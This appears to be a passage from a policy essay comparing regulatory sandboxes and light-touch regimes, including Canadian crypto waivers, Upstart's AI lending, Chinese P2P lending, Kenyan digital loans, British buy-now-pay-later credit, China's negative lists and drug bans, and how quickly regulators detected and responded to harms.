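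In *Sandbox Fictions*, University of Ottawa law professor Douglas Sarro examines how Canadian regulators developed their approach to these platforms. He credits the regulators with reducing the most serious risk, that managers would steal clients' assets or fail to keep them safe, but finds that they seldom anticipated other problems. They tended to act when a risk resembled one familiar from ordinary securities trading, or after customers had suffered enough harm to draw public attention to the regulators' inaction.

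The dates support Sarro, since the main consultation followed Quadriga's collapse and the stricter undertakings followed the failures of 2022. Even the sandbox's main success involved a familiar harm, because safekeeping of clients' assets is a very old concern in finance. Sarro's study covers one industry in one country and cannot show what would have happened without a sandbox. But it is the best evidence available on what regulators notice while running one, and it gives little reason to expect them to find unfamiliar harms early.

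The boundary of the sandbox was also vague. Canadian regulators kept using individual waivers long after the platforms had officially left the sandbox, although a firm is supposed to either stop or follow the ordinary rules after trying its product under temporary terms. When Sarro wrote, 19 platforms were operating under these waivers. The CSA first issued a decision for the platform Netcoins in September 2021 and amended it in March 2022 and October 2023.

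Long-lasting waivers have an advantage when harms appear late, because the regulator can keep checking a firm and tighten its terms years after a short test would have ended. Ontario's regulator, for example, reviewed six platforms to see whether they were keeping to their terms on knowing their customers and limiting how much each customer could invest, and published the results in December 2024. Mondaq's *Best practices from the Ontario Securities Commission* summarises the review.

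The drawback is that outsiders cannot easily tell what the rules are. Sarro found that terms sometimes differed between platforms with no public explanation. In 2023 and 2024, regulators tolerated trading in stablecoins (crypto assets designed to keep a steady value, usually against the dollar) even though their public statements suggested that this broke the platforms' terms. Regulators also let Wealthsimple offer all its crypto customers staking, in which owners lock up coins to help run a network and earn rewards. The public learned of the decision only when the company announced it, according to The Logic's *With crypto staking approvals, Canada's securities regulators mark another world first*. This secrecy makes it harder for researchers and consumer groups to notice harms that regulators miss.

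### An AI lender in the United States

In September 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US federal regulator of consumer lending, gave a no-action letter to Upstart, a California company that arranges consumer loans. Upstart uses machine learning to assess applicants, partly on their education and work history. The bureau's staff said they had no present intention of taking action against Upstart's model under the federal law on credit discrimination. In return, Upstart agreed to report data on its lending and test for unequal effects.

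In August 2019, the CFPB published results showing that Upstart's model approved 27 percent more applicants than a traditional model would have, at interest rates 16 percent lower on average, with no disparities that called for further analysis. Upstart had run the tests itself. Because they compared its model with the traditional one, they might not flag a gap between Black and white applicants if the traditional model produced one just as large.

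The Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, gave the first prominent warning in February 2020. Its researchers requested loan quotes for imaginary applicants who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid about $3,500 more on a five-year loan of $30,000 than a graduate of New York University. Anyone could check the results, but the comparison covered too few universities to show how widespread the problem was.

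By then Upstart had been lending for about six years and had held the letter for almost two and a half. The CFPB issued a new letter in November 2020. In December, Upstart agreed with the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending.

In 2021 the monitor found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate than white ones. The gap alone does not prove illegal discrimination, since a lender may defend it if the model serves a legitimate purpose and no fairer model works as well. The monitor then looked for a fairer model, but reported in March 2024, in its final report, that it and Upstart could not agree on whether the company should adopt one. The CFPB had already ended its letter in June 2022 at the request of Upstart, which wanted to change its model without waiting for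 the bureau to review each change.

The monitoring was voluntary, so it did not end the delay in responding. But it produced better evidence than the arrangement with the regulator had, because the monitor was independent and directly compared Black applicants with white applicants.

### Who learns what from a sandbox?

Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, argues in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, a critical review from 2025, that sandboxes are a poor way for regulators to learn. Because participation is voluntary, she argues, regulators learn nothing from firms that don't need a sandbox because their products already comply with the law, or from firms that claim the law doesn't apply to them. Quadriga made that claim. Sandboxes also include few firms. Buckley and colleagues (2020), in *Building Fintech Ecosystems*, counted fewer than 120 participants in the British sandbox since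 its start, a tiny share of the country's financial firms.

Allen's second concern is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to put an industry's interests ahead of the public's. This can happen without corruption. A case officer who hears about a product mainly from its maker may come to see it as the maker does, and an agency that has selected a firm has a stake in its success. Allen expects such an agency to be less willing to share bad news with other regulators. This is plausible, but she does not measure how often it has happened in sandboxes.

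There is firmer evidence on the cost of sandboxes. A 2019 review by the office of the United Nations Secretary-General's special advocate for inclusive finance and a research centre at Cambridge found that almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox needs. The review concluded that regulators could settle most of the questions raised in sandbox tests without a live test, and that advice offices might achieve similar results for less money. A survey the same year by CGAP, a financial inclusion group housed at the World Bank, found that a sandbox could cost more than $1 million to run.

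Working across borders has been harder still. Allen describes a joint trial that an international network of regulators opened in 2020. It drew 38 applications, nine passed the assessment, and only two firms reached live testing.

Defenders reply that sandboxes let regulators see how their rules work in practice and revise them. *How Regulatory Sandbox Programs Can Promote Technological Innovation and Consumer Welfare*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, makes this case. *The Sandbox Paradox*, a law review article, lists quick adjustment by firms and regulators among the possible benefits, though it also raises the concern that sandboxes give some firms a privilege. In a recent example, the FCA brought together firms that plan to issue stablecoins in Britain so that they could try out proposed requirements before the new rules for crypto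 assets took effect.

That is useful learning, and a regulator could hardly get it from laboratory tests. But most of the evidence for it comes from regulators' own accounts, and it concerns how rules affect businesses. Learning how a product affects its customers takes different data and usually more time. The Competitive Enterprise Institute hopes sandboxes will lead to rules that are friendlier to business and innovation, which could happen even if no one discovered any harms.

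Dardykina (2025), in *Is There Enough Sand in the Sandbox?*, complains that nobody has made a genuine effort to assess how well sandboxes work, even as the European Union extends them to AI. In Britain, at least, part of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. The FCA publishes the names of the firms it admits to its sandbox, and customers can take unresolved disputes with financial firms to an official ombudsman. Matching the two sets of records would show whether sandbox firms draw more complaints than their competitors, and how many years after the test the complaints begin.

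## What happened to new financial products under light rules?

Most new financial products reach the public without first being tested in a regulatory sandbox. China's online lending platforms, Kenya's mobile money and app-based loans, and Britain's interest-free instalment credit all launched this way and grew large enough to leave a record of benefits, warnings and official action.

### China's peer-to-peer lenders

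A peer-to-peer (P2P) lending platform is a website that matches people with money to lend with people or small firms seeking loans. In the original design, the platform is only an "information intermediary." It checks borrowers and takes a fee, but the lender bears the loss if a borrower defaults.

Paipaidai, usually counted as China's first peer-to-peer lending platform, opened in 2007. *Too Much Technology and Too Little Regulation?* (Chen, Deakin and colleagues, 2021) reports that platforms did not have to register with a financial regulator and that most set themselves up as consultancies with very little capital. They met a need because state-owned banks preferred to lend to state-owned firms and paid savers about 3 percent, while most platforms offered more than 10 percent.

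Chen, Kavuri and Milne (2021), in *PS14 Lessons from the rise and fall of Chinese peer-to-peer lending*, give two reasons why officials held back. The government wanted a new source of credit for small firms, and it thought the industry was small enough to close if things went wrong.

The China Banking Regulatory Commission (CBRC) gave an early warning on 13 September 2011, telling banks that P2P lending was likely to turn into illegal fund-raising without close supervision, according to China Daily's *Banking watchdog warns of P2P loan risk* (2011). The CBRC urged banks to keep their staff out of the business but put no duties on the platforms. China then had about 50 platforms, which arranged roughly $500 million in loans that year.

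The 2011 notice was a forecast, and evidence followed around 2013, when the central bank surveyed platforms in Hunan, Shanghai and Chongqing. It found platforms that pooled customers' money, sold investment products and promised unrealistic guarantees, according to ChinaFile's *Central Bank Raises the Red Flag over P2P Lending Risks*. The founder of one small platform had already disappeared, leaving at least six million yuan unpaid. The central bank called a meeting about regulation, but most of the officials there thought regulation was premature because the industry was tiny next to the trust and securities fund markets. They also had not decided who should oversee the industry.

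Comparing the industry with the rest of finance was a sensible way to judge whether it could bring down the banks, but a poor guide to how many savers might lose their money, which depended on growth. Annual lending doubled about every six months between 2011 and 2015, when it reached $147 billion.

### How matching turned into guaranteeing

Lenders had little information for judging borrowers. In 2014 only a third of Chinese adults had a credit score, compared with 89 percent of Americans. A platform could reassure lenders by promising to repay them if a borrower defaulted. *Why did the Peer-to-peer Lending Market Fail in China?* (Huang, 2022) dates the shift toward these guarantees to the years after 2012, when competition for lenders' money became intense. The head of one platform told ChinaFile that sites without guarantees could not attract users. By 2016 almost every platform had become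 a kind of unlicensed bank.

These platforms had far less capital than banks. In mid-2014 the average platform had registered capital of about 24 million yuan, or $3.8 million. Platforms usually set aside 1 to 2 percent of each investment to cover bad loans, but one chief executive put the industry's average bad-loan ratio above 3 percent. On 100 million yuan of loans, the reserve would fall short by at least a million yuan unless the platform recovered some of the bad debt. A growing platform could cover the shortfall with money from new lenders without outsiders noticing. When new money slowed, a few defaults could use up the reserve and start a run.

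Some platforms made loans themselves and resold them. An executive told Chen, Deakin and colleagues that one well-known company charged borrowers 30 percent, paid lenders 10 percent and used the difference to cover its risk. The executive thought a platform that earned only matching fees was "doomed", because others would take the profit and it would be blamed for defaults.

In an economic model of this market by Huang and two co-authors, each platform's incentive to offer guarantees grows as the number of platforms rises. Lenders who take the guarantees at face value make the problem worse. Forcing only some platforms to disclose their finances may not help, since these lenders can move to platforms that disclose nothing and therefore look safer. If the model is right, a six-month trial of a few honest platforms would not have revealed the danger, because it came from competition among thousands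 of platforms.

### Ezubao and the rules that followed

Ezubao was a cruder case, in which about 95 percent of the advertised projects were fake. It took money from July 2014 until police shut it down in December 2015. It collected more than 58 billion yuan from over 900,000 people and defaulted on nearly 37 billion, according to China Daily's *Billions recovered from high-profile P2P fraud case in China* (2016). Police had recovered over 10 billion yuan by November 2016. Investors waited more than four years after the collapse for a Beijing court to begin returning about 35 percent of their money, as Song reported in *Investors in Ezubao Ponzi scheme finally get 35% of their money back*.

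Fraud and unlicensed deposit-taking were already illegal. An editorial in the Chinese financial magazine Caixin later claimed it had been well known between 2012 and 2015 that many platforms were breaking these laws. So the permissive default explains only part of the failure, because nobody had the job of checking whether platforms followed the existing rules.

The government issued its first guidelines in July 2015. The main rules followed in August 2016 and barred platforms from taking deposits, pooling assets or guaranteeing returns, as Fortune (2016) reported. Platforms also had to keep lenders' money at a bank, limit the size of loans and register with local authorities. The main rules therefore came almost five years after the CBRC's warning and about three years after the central bank's survey. Annual lending had grown about 600-fold since 2011, to $310 billion, and the number of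 investors had reached nearly 14 million.

Even then lending kept growing, peaking at 2.8 trillion yuan (about $415 billion) in 2017. Registration proved impossible in practice. A Shenzhen lawyer told Chen, Deakin and colleagues that platforms there seemed to need approval from seven government departments. They also needed an account at a bank with a local subsidiary, which ruled out small banks. The large banks that qualified charged about ten times as much and had little interest in the work. Platforms were neither approved nor closed, and some borrowers may have stopped paying, hoping nobody could sue them.

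In the summer of 2018, 243 Chinese peer-to-peer lending platforms failed within about three months, and lenders protested in the streets. The government ordered four state-owned companies that manage bad debts to intervene, and then began winding the industry down. According to Caixin's *China's 4-Year Crackdown Leaves Just Three P2P Lenders Standing* (2020), three platforms were left in early November 2020, and on 27 November the regulator announced that none remained.

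Failed platforms still owed investors more than 800 billion yuan (about $115 billion) in August 2020. Police had recovered just over 80 billion by the following February, as Tang (2021) reported in *Chinese Police Snatch Back 80 Billion Yuan From Disgraced P2P Platforms*. Some early companies survived the ban by changing their business. In May 2026, one of them, CreditEase, suspended payments on investment products worth an estimated 30 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *China’s CreditEase Freezes $4.4 Billion Wealth Products as Shadow Banking Risks Reemerge* (2026).

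### Why local regulators missed it

An official in Wenzhou, a centre of private lending, told Chen, Deakin and colleagues that even in 2015 the CBRC knew little about what P2P firms were doing. City finance offices were closer to the firms, but they were supposed to develop the local financial market as well as prevent fraud. *Business Friendliness* (2021), a study of almost 3,000 failed platforms, found that owners ran off with the money more often in provinces with business-friendly policies. That is consistent with local officials going easy on a promising industry, although such provinces may also have attracted more dishonest founders.

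Thousands of platforms already existed when the 2016 rules gave local authorities clear responsibility for supervision. An official at the banking regulator called the task "mission impossible" in an interview with Asian Legal Business. Wang (2021), in *The Fall of Online P2P Lending in China*, blames the industry's disappearance mainly on the division of supervision between central and local government.

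Scrutiny seems to have affected how platforms behaved. In *The failure of Chinese peer-to-peer lending platforms*, He and Li (2020) found that owners of failing platforms were much less likely to abscond just before major political events, when the authorities were presumably least willing to tolerate a scandal.

Chen, Hu and Zhang (2023), in *Monitoring Fintech Firms*, tested the value of scrutiny more directly by measuring the driving distance from 5,984 platforms to the local regulator's office and tracking which platforms closed between 2007 and 2019. Platforms farther from the office collapsed more often, and were more likely to end in fraud and less likely to close in an orderly way.

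Dishonest founders might choose remote offices, so the researchers looked for changes in distance that the platforms had not chosen. Hangzhou's city government, including its finance office, moved about six kilometres in October 2016. Platforms that ended up farther from it failed more often from the second year after the move, while those that ended up nearer showed no significant change. This makes a citywide slump an unlikely explanation, but if distance matters, the nearer platforms should have failed less often. The researchers also found fewer collapses after a subway station opened within a kilometre of a platform. This evidence is weaker, because a station makes an office easier to reach for customers and staff as well as inspectors.

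Distance from the regulator probably had only a small effect on whether platforms collapsed. Chen, Hu and Zhang report that a 10 percent increase in distance raises the likelihood of collapse by 10.2 percent, but their formula would give 10 percent even if distance had no effect. Read in the usual way, their estimate means that doubling the distance raised the yearly chance of collapse by a little under one percentage point, when the average was about 27 percent. They also found that officials visited distant platforms less often, and that distance mattered less where cities spent more on supervision. Visits seem to have helped, but being close to the regulator did not keep most platforms from collapsing.

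### Milder outcomes in Britain and the United States

Peer-to-peer lending began in Britain, where Zopa opened in 2005. Neither Britain nor the United States had a collapse on China's scale. In 2017, this lending totaled $6 billion in Britain, $17 billion in the United States and $328 billion in China. A few large platforms dominated the British and American markets, and Huang reports that they left the risk of default with lenders.

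Britain regulated lending platforms lightly at first. Before 2014 a platform had to pass a basic fitness test to get a consumer credit licence, but nobody supervised it continuously afterwards. From April 2014 it needed authorisation from the FCA, which set rules on capital and on protecting clients' money. British platforms had arranged about $750 million in loans in 2013, so full regulation arrived while the market was still small. American regulators applied existing securities law, which also made entry harder.

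Investors could still lose money. The British property-lending platform Lendy had FCA authorisation when it collapsed in 2019 with more than £160 million in outstanding loans. Regulation does not fully explain the milder outcome, since both countries also had better credit records and more professional investors than China. But entry requirements probably helped keep the number of platforms low enough to supervise.

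### Mobile money and app loans in Kenya

The Kenyan phone company Safaricom launched M-Pesa in March 2007. The service lets people send money by text message and exchange it for cash at local shops. No Kenyan law covered it, because Safaricom was not a bank. The Central Bank of Kenya examined the plan and wrote that it had no objection, provided that Safaricom kept customers' money in trust at a commercial bank, did not lend it out, and reported to the central bank regularly.

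M-Pesa started without a specific law, but the regulator understood the service it was monitoring and had set terms beforehand. When commercial banks complained in late 2008, the government ordered an audit, which found the service sound. Parliament passed a payments law in 2011, and detailed regulations followed in 2014, by which time most households used mobile money.

The benefits of M-Pesa, Kenya's mobile money service, were large. In *The Long-Run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money*, Suri and Jack (2016) compared households in places where the number of M-Pesa agents grew quickly with households in places where it grew slowly. They estimated that the service had lifted 194,000 Kenyan households, or 2 percent of the total, out of poverty. Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere (2019) objected that the study neglected debt and the failure of many small businesses that mobile money had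 helped to start.

Debt became the main concern as companies began to lend through M-Pesa. In November 2012 Safaricom and a commercial bank introduced M-Shwari, which offers small loans. Lending apps such as Tala and Branch followed from about 2014. They took no deposits, so banking law did not apply to them. Some lenders phoned borrowers' relatives or employers to shame them into paying.

*A Digital Credit Revolution* (Kaffenberger, Totolo and Soursourian, 2018) gave a credible warning based on survey data. More than a quarter of Kenyan adults had taken a digital loan. About half of these borrowers had repaid a loan late, and about one in eight had defaulted. But Suri, Bharadwaj and Jack (2021) found that households that qualified for M-Shwari loans were less likely to cut necessary spending after a setback, based on a comparison of people just above and just below the credit-score cutoff.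 M-Shwari was a supervised bank's product, so this finding may not hold for the unlicensed apps.

In April 2020 the central bank stopped unregulated lenders from reporting defaulters to credit bureaus, which removed one of their harsher ways of pressing borrowers to repay. Parliament gave the bank the power to license these lenders in December 2021, and full regulation took effect in March 2022, about four years after the survey evidence. Digital lenders now need a licence, must disclose their charges, and may not threaten borrowers or contact people in their phone books about a debt. By September 2022 the central bank had received 288 applications and granted 10.

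### Buy now, pay later in Britain

"Buy now, pay later" credit lets a shopper split a purchase into a few interest-free payments, while the shop pays the lender a fee. British law had long exempted interest-free credit from regulation if customers repaid it within 12 months in no more than 12 instalments. Lawmakers meant the exemption for ordinary arrangements such as invoices and club memberships. Firms such as Sweden's Klarna used it in the 2010s to build a mass lending business. According to the FCA, such lending was only about £60 million in 2017.

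Christopher Woolard, a former interim head of the FCA, reviewed buy-now-pay-later lending for the regulator and reported in February 2021. Its use had nearly quadrupled in 2020, to £2.7 billion. Each loan was small, but lenders did not have to check whether customers could afford it, and most of the debt did not show up in credit records. Woolard calculated that a shopper could easily build up about £1,000 of debt that other lenders could not see. He called for urgent regulation, and the government agreed at once.

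Regulation of buy now, pay later lending in the UK then took more than five years to take effect. The Treasury consulted in 2021, published draft legislation in 2023 and let it stall. A new government consulted again in 2024. Parliament approved the change in 2025, requiring lenders to have FCA authorisation or a temporary permission from 15 July 2026. The rules include affordability checks, clearer information and access to the financial ombudsman. Shops that lend their own money directly to customers remain exempt, as do loans made before the start date.

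In the meantime, lending grew to more than £13 billion in 2024, nearly five times the figure in Woolard's report. In 2022 the FCA used general contract law to make several lenders improve their terms, and some agreed to refund late fees. The regulator could not require affordability checks, because the exemption was set in law and only the government and Parliament could remove it.

### Early benefits, close watching and slow responses

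| Product | Launch | First credible warning | Main binding action | Growth in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese P2P lending | 2007 | 2011 notice; survey around 2013 | August 2016 | $0.5 billion a year in 2011 to $310 billion in 2016 |
| Kenyan digital loans | 2012 | 2018 | March 2022 | No consistent series |
| British buy now, pay later | 2010s | February 2021 | July 2026 | £2.7 billion in 2020 to over £13 billion in 2024 |

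Officials had good reasons to allow these products. Small Chinese firms gained access to credit, Kenyans could send money cheaply, and British shoppers avoided interest. But these early benefits were a poor predictor of later safety, because the Chinese platforms changed their business as they competed, and Kenya's debt problems came from loans that did not exist when M-Pesa launched.

Close supervision worked best for M-Pesa, where one regulator dealt with one company and could set conditions from the start. China had more than 3,600 peer-to-peer lending platforms at the peak in November 2015, and most had never had to show their accounts to a financial regulator. By the time local officials were clearly made responsible for them, even a well-staffed office would have struggled to find the fraudulent platforms before they ran out of money.

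Britain's regulator and government had both accepted the warning by February 2021, so better detection would not have made their response faster. A standing power to withdraw the exemption once lending passed a certain size could have saved years. The delay did less damage than China's because individual debts were small and lenders could refund unfair fees, whereas many Chinese savers lost money that nobody could recover.

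## How quickly do negative lists take in something new?

A negative list in effect exempts everything its drafters did not think of, so anyone can take up a harmful new activity until it is added to the list. Ending a legal exemption can take years. Britain needed more than five to end one for interest-free credit. China offers good evidence on how long additions to a negative list take, because its lists cover a whole economy and the government publishes each edition. Trade treaties and drug laws use similar lists, but keeping those up to date is harder because treaty partners promise not to add to theirs and drug makers redesign their products to stay off the list.

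### China's two lists

China has one negative list for foreign investors and another for everyone. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, writes both with the commerce ministry, and the market regulator helps with the second.

The foreign-investment list names the fields that foreigners may not enter, or may enter only under certain conditions. The current edition, the National Development and Reform Commission's *外商投资准入特别管理措施（负面清单）（2024年版）* (2024), has 29 items. It bars foreign investment in gene therapy, for example, and requires Chinese control of nuclear power stations. Foreigners may enter any other field on the same terms as Chinese firms, though a security review can still stop an investment.

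Until 2018, foreign investors had to use a catalogue that sorted industries into encouraged, restricted and prohibited. *Negative list is positive for investments* (Zhao, 2025) reports that new kinds of business often did not fit the catalogue, and that cautious officials tended to keep them out. The negative list allowed such businesses by default.

China's market-access negative list applies to both Chinese and foreign firms. After trials in about 15 cities and provinces, the government issued the first nationwide edition in December 2018, with 151 items, according to *China Releases Nationwide Negative List* (2018) by UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body. The count fell to 131 in 2019 and 123 in December 2020, according to UNCTAD's *Releasing 2020 Negative List for market access* (2020). It was 117 in March 2022 and 106 in April 2025.

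The first revisions came about a year apart, but the latest came just over three years after the one before it. The foreign-investment list also went almost three years without a new edition before November 2024, and it still had 29 items in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *稳外资新政发布 教育、金融、医药等成开放重点* (2026).

Any firm may start a business that did not exist when officials wrote China's market-access list, provided that it obeys general law. A ministry cannot require a permit for the new business on its own authority. The National Development and Reform Commission's *市场准入负面清单（2025 年版）* (2025) requires every entry on the list to rest on a law, a regulation or decision of the State Council (China's cabinet), or a local regulation. Provincial governments may set temporary measures. Ministries may do so to prevent a sudden major economic risk, but only with the consent of the Communist Party leadership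 and the State Council. Because the ministries' power is meant for sudden economic risks, it suits a financial panic better than an illness that takes ten years to appear.

The market-access list collects restrictions that lawmakers have already made elsewhere, and officials cannot add their own. It leaves out rules that apply only after a firm has entered a market, so an unlisted business may still have to meet safety standards.

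### What the shrinking count leaves out

The number of items on China's negative list is a poor measure of how open the market is. *2025 China Market Access Negative List* (Huld, 2025) explains that six of the 11 items that disappeared between 2022 and 2025 were in finance, where officials had largely merged old entries into broader ones. The first item on the list alone covers 153 prohibitions in an appendix.

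The National Development and Reform Commission gave a more detailed count in an official interview, *国家发展改革委有关负责人就《市场准入负面清单（2025 年版）》答记者问* (2025). The number of specific nationwide measures under the items fell by 3.5 percent, from 486 to 469, while the number of items fell by 9 percent.

Old entries can also stay on the list after the thing they regulate has disappeared. The 2025 edition still bars online lending platforms from thirteen kinds of activity, years after the last peer-to-peer platform closed.

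The foreign-investment list understates the restrictions even more. In *Reality check*, an analysis for the German research institute MERICS, Gunter pointed out that a field can be dropped from that list and still require a licence under the market-access list. China removed its limits on foreign insurance companies in 2020, for example, but an insurer could apply for only one provincial licence at a time, and each commonly took a year, so covering the whole country would take about three decades. In a 2021 survey by the European Union's chamber of commerce in China, 12 percent of member companies reported direct barriers such as the negative list, down from 15 percent a year earlier. The share reporting indirect barriers, such as licensing, rose from 30 to 33 percent.

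Chinese firms meet unofficial barriers too. By 2025 the NDRC and other departments had publicised 115 cases in which authorities obstructed businesses that the list left open. The NDRC admitted that companies in new fields often struggle to enter because standards and supervision are missing. It also said that such fields change too quickly to manage with traditional permits. It has used local trials to write entry standards, including some for unmanned vehicles in Hefei and Guangzhou's Nansha district.

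In practice, then, China's default is less permissive than it appears from the list. But licensing queues and unhelpful local offices delay safe and dangerous products alike, without identifying which are dangerous.

### Drones and e-cigarettes

The 2025 edition added several restrictions, though the total number fell. Organisations that fly any but the smallest drones now need an operating certificate. Makers and sellers of e-cigarettes need approval from the tobacco authority. New entries also limit who may sell medicines and medical devices online, but the edition dropped the separate approval for websites that provide information about medicines.

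The NDRC cited an existing law or regulation as the basis for each of these additions. The dates for e-cigarettes and drones show how far the list lagged behind those rules.

| Step | E-cigarettes | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| On sale in China | 2004 | 2013 (mass-market models) |
| First credible warning | July 2009 | December 2013 |
| First national rule | August 2018 (sales to minors) | June 2017 (registration) |
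| State Council regulation behind the listing | November 2021 | In force January 2024 |
| Entry on the market-access list | April 2025 | April 2025 |

The Chinese pharmacist Hon Lik developed the modern e-cigarette, which went on sale in 2004. In 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration issued a warning after its laboratory found cancer-causing chemicals in cartridges from two brands. Chinese officials did not know how to classify the product. *Electronic cigarette use in China* reports that it did not count as a medicine, a health product, a medical device or tobacco, and that state control was "almost non-existent."

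In March 2017, Shanghai extended its smoking ban to all indoor public places. Calls about e-cigarettes to the city's health hotline peaked as the ban took effect, and many callers asked whether it covered e-cigarettes, according to *A content analysis of e-cigarette related calls to the Shanghai health hotline*. That October, when e-cigarettes had been on sale for thirteen years, a project to write a national standard identified the tobacco authority as the responsible regulator.

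China's August 2018 rule against selling e-cigarettes to minors was a circular from two agencies, with no specific law or State Council regulation behind it. By then, the market was large. *An observational study of the marketing practice of e-cigarette specialty stores* puts the number of adult users in 2018 and 2019 at about 16.9 million. Before 2018, about 80 percent of sales were online, where a seller cannot easily check a customer's age. Retail sales reached 19.7 billion yuan in 2021, 36 percent more than the year before.

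In November 2021, the State Council amended its tobacco regulation to bring e-cigarettes under the rules for ordinary cigarettes. Detailed measures and a mandatory product standard followed in 2022, as *Governing E-cigarettes in China* describes. The response therefore took nine years if the 2018 circular counts as binding, and twelve if it does not. The harm caused by the delay is uncertain, because smokers who switch to e-cigarettes probably reduce their risk, while teenagers who take them up but would never have smoked increase theirs. The tobacco authority also runs the state cigarette monopoly, so it had commercial as well as health reasons to take control.

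A new edition of the market-access list came out in March 2022, four months after the amendment, but e-cigarettes did not appear on it until the next edition, three years later. For most of that time, an entrepreneur who read only the list would have thought the business was open to anyone, when it required a licence.

China acted faster on drones because their dangers were easier to see. In December 2013, an unauthorised mapping flight near Beijing delayed airliners, and the air force brought the drone down. In April 2017, drones disrupted more than 100 flights at Chengdu's airport. Within weeks, the aviation authority ordered owners to register every drone of 250 grams or more. China had about 1.27 million registered drones at the end of 2023, just before the State Council's regulation took effect, and more than 2 million a year later. The entry for drones on the market-access list came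 15 months after the regulation took effect.

The list followed other regulation for both e-cigarettes and drones. This last step of the delay had little effect because firms already had to obey the underlying rules. The list was not responsible for the earlier delay either, since most of it occurred before the first nationwide edition existed. Both products were open by default because no law mentioned them.

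Zhao argues that because a negative list weakens control over entry, supervision afterwards must be stronger. The 2025 edition of the list requires departments to supervise firms after entry according to their existing responsibilities, but a new kind of business may not yet be any department's responsibility. E-cigarettes, for example, had no clear national regulator before October 2017, much like peer-to-peer lending in its early years.

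### Lists that governments have promised not to lengthen

A government can add to its own list whenever it wants to and has the votes, but a treaty takes away some of that freedom. Under the World Trade Organization's 1995 services agreement, each country opens its market mainly in the sectors it names. Many later agreements, including the successors to the 1994 North American Free Trade Agreement and the 2018 trans-Pacific trade pact, instead use negative lists, a method negotiators sum up as "list it or lose it." Every service these agreements cover is open unless a country listed it as an exception.

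A country can usually keep an existing restriction by listing it, but a standstill clause forbids making the restriction tighter. For example, a country that limits foreigners to owning 49 percent of a rental company may not lower the limit to 30 percent. A ratchet clause also locks in any later relaxation, so if the country raises the limit to 100 percent to attract investors, it may not go back to 49.

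Suppose a country signs such a treaty in 2015 and reserves nothing that would cover scooter rental. In 2018, several foreign firms put thousands of electric scooters on its streets, and by 2021 hospitals are reporting a steady rise in head injuries. The government wants to allow only three rental firms until it knows more, but the treaty forbids limits on the number of suppliers in sectors the country did not reserve. The government may still set speed limits and require helmets and insurance if it treats foreign and domestic firms alike. It may also defend the cap as necessary to protect health, but a tribunal could ask whether milder measures would have worked.

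The United States had a similar problem with online gambling, even though it had agreed to open only the sectors it listed. In 1994, before online betting was an industry, it opened "other recreational services" to foreign suppliers. Antigua, a Caribbean state with many betting sites, filed a complaint in 2003. In 2005 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges ruled that the commitment covered gambling and that a complete ban amounted to a quota of zero. They accepted that the US could in principle restrict gambling to protect public morals, but found it had not shown that its laws treated domestic and foreign betting on horse races alike. In 2007 the US began to withdraw the commitment, which required it to negotiate compensation with its trading partners.

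The usual remedy is a reservation for future measures, in which a country keeps the right to adopt any rule in a named field. A reservation covering vehicle rental would have let the country in the example cap its scooter firms. But negotiators have to foresee the right field. Japan has dealt with this in some agreements by keeping the same right for services that nobody recognised, or that were technically impossible, when the agreement took effect. Trading partners have reason to resist this wording because it lets a government close its market to the newest and perhaps most valuable services.

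### Lists that makers try to stay off

Unlike drone and e-cigarette makers, makers of illegal drugs design their products around a list. Drug laws traditionally name the substances they ban, so a chemist can alter part of a banned molecule and sell the result legally until the government lists that too. Officials call these drugs new psychoactive substances, and shops used to sell them as "legal highs."

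In April 2010, Britain banned mephedrone, a popular stimulant, together with its close chemical relatives. Sellers turned to naphyrone, which the ban didn't cover, and the government banned that in July. From 2011, ministers could ban a substance for up to a year while experts studied it. This let the government respond faster, but officials still had to identify each drug first.

The European Union's drugs agency counted 14 new psychoactive substances in 2005 and 101 in 2014, or about two a week. The number fell to 66 in 2016 and 26 in 2023, then rose to 47 in 2024. By then the agency was monitoring more than 1,000 substances. A list that adds one molecule at a time can hardly keep up, especially since scientists need months or years to learn what each drug does to people.

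Governments can instead ban whole chemical families. China did this in May 2019 with fentanyls, a group of very strong opioids. New fentanyls almost stopped appearing in Europe, but nitazenes, another family of opioids, took their place. Some nitazenes are stronger than fentanyl.

In May 2016 Britain went further with the Psychoactive Substances Act, which banned the supply of anything that affects the mind and is likely to be used for that purpose, apart from listed exceptions such as alcohol, nicotine, caffeine and medicines. Until then, supplying a drug had been legal unless it was on the list of banned drugs.

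The open trade collapsed. A 2018 Home Office review found that more than 300 shops had closed or stopped selling these drugs. The share of adults who had used one in the past year fell from 0.7 percent before the Act to 0.4 percent soon afterwards. But street dealers took over some of the trade, and synthetic cannabis remained a serious problem in prisons and among homeless people. Deaths involving new psychoactive substances in England and Wales fell from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, then rose to 125 in 2018.

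The Act does not explain all of the initial fall, because fewer new drugs were reaching Europe anyway. Still, the quick closure of the shops is good evidence that a general ban works on sellers who have premises and a business to lose. Most regulated industries are far more like the shops than the dealers who replaced them, who were already breaking the law.

### When a list keeps up

A negative list works well when new firms keep entering an activity but the activity stays recognisable. Officials will recognise a new nuclear power station, for example, whichever firm builds it. A list can also handle rapid change within a category if it defines the category broadly enough. China's market-access list requires approval for new chemical substances, apart from those that need only a filing, so it may already cover chemicals that nobody has invented yet.

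No existing entry covered e-cigarettes, which fell between tobacco and medicine, or online lenders, which fell between banks and consultancies. Lawmakers who list risky uses of AI have to draw the same kind of boundaries. A broad category covers more new products and services, but it also blocks harmless ones. Britain accepted this when it banned drugs that nobody had yet tested.

When a list's existing categories don't cover something new, the revision schedule matters only if listing itself creates the restriction. With three years between editions, a restriction that arises at a random time would wait 18 months on average for the next one. In China most of that wait was harmless, because licensing rules already applied. If a business were unrestricted until it was listed, use that doubles every six months would grow eightfold in 18 months.

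## Can a government undo an investment it allowed?

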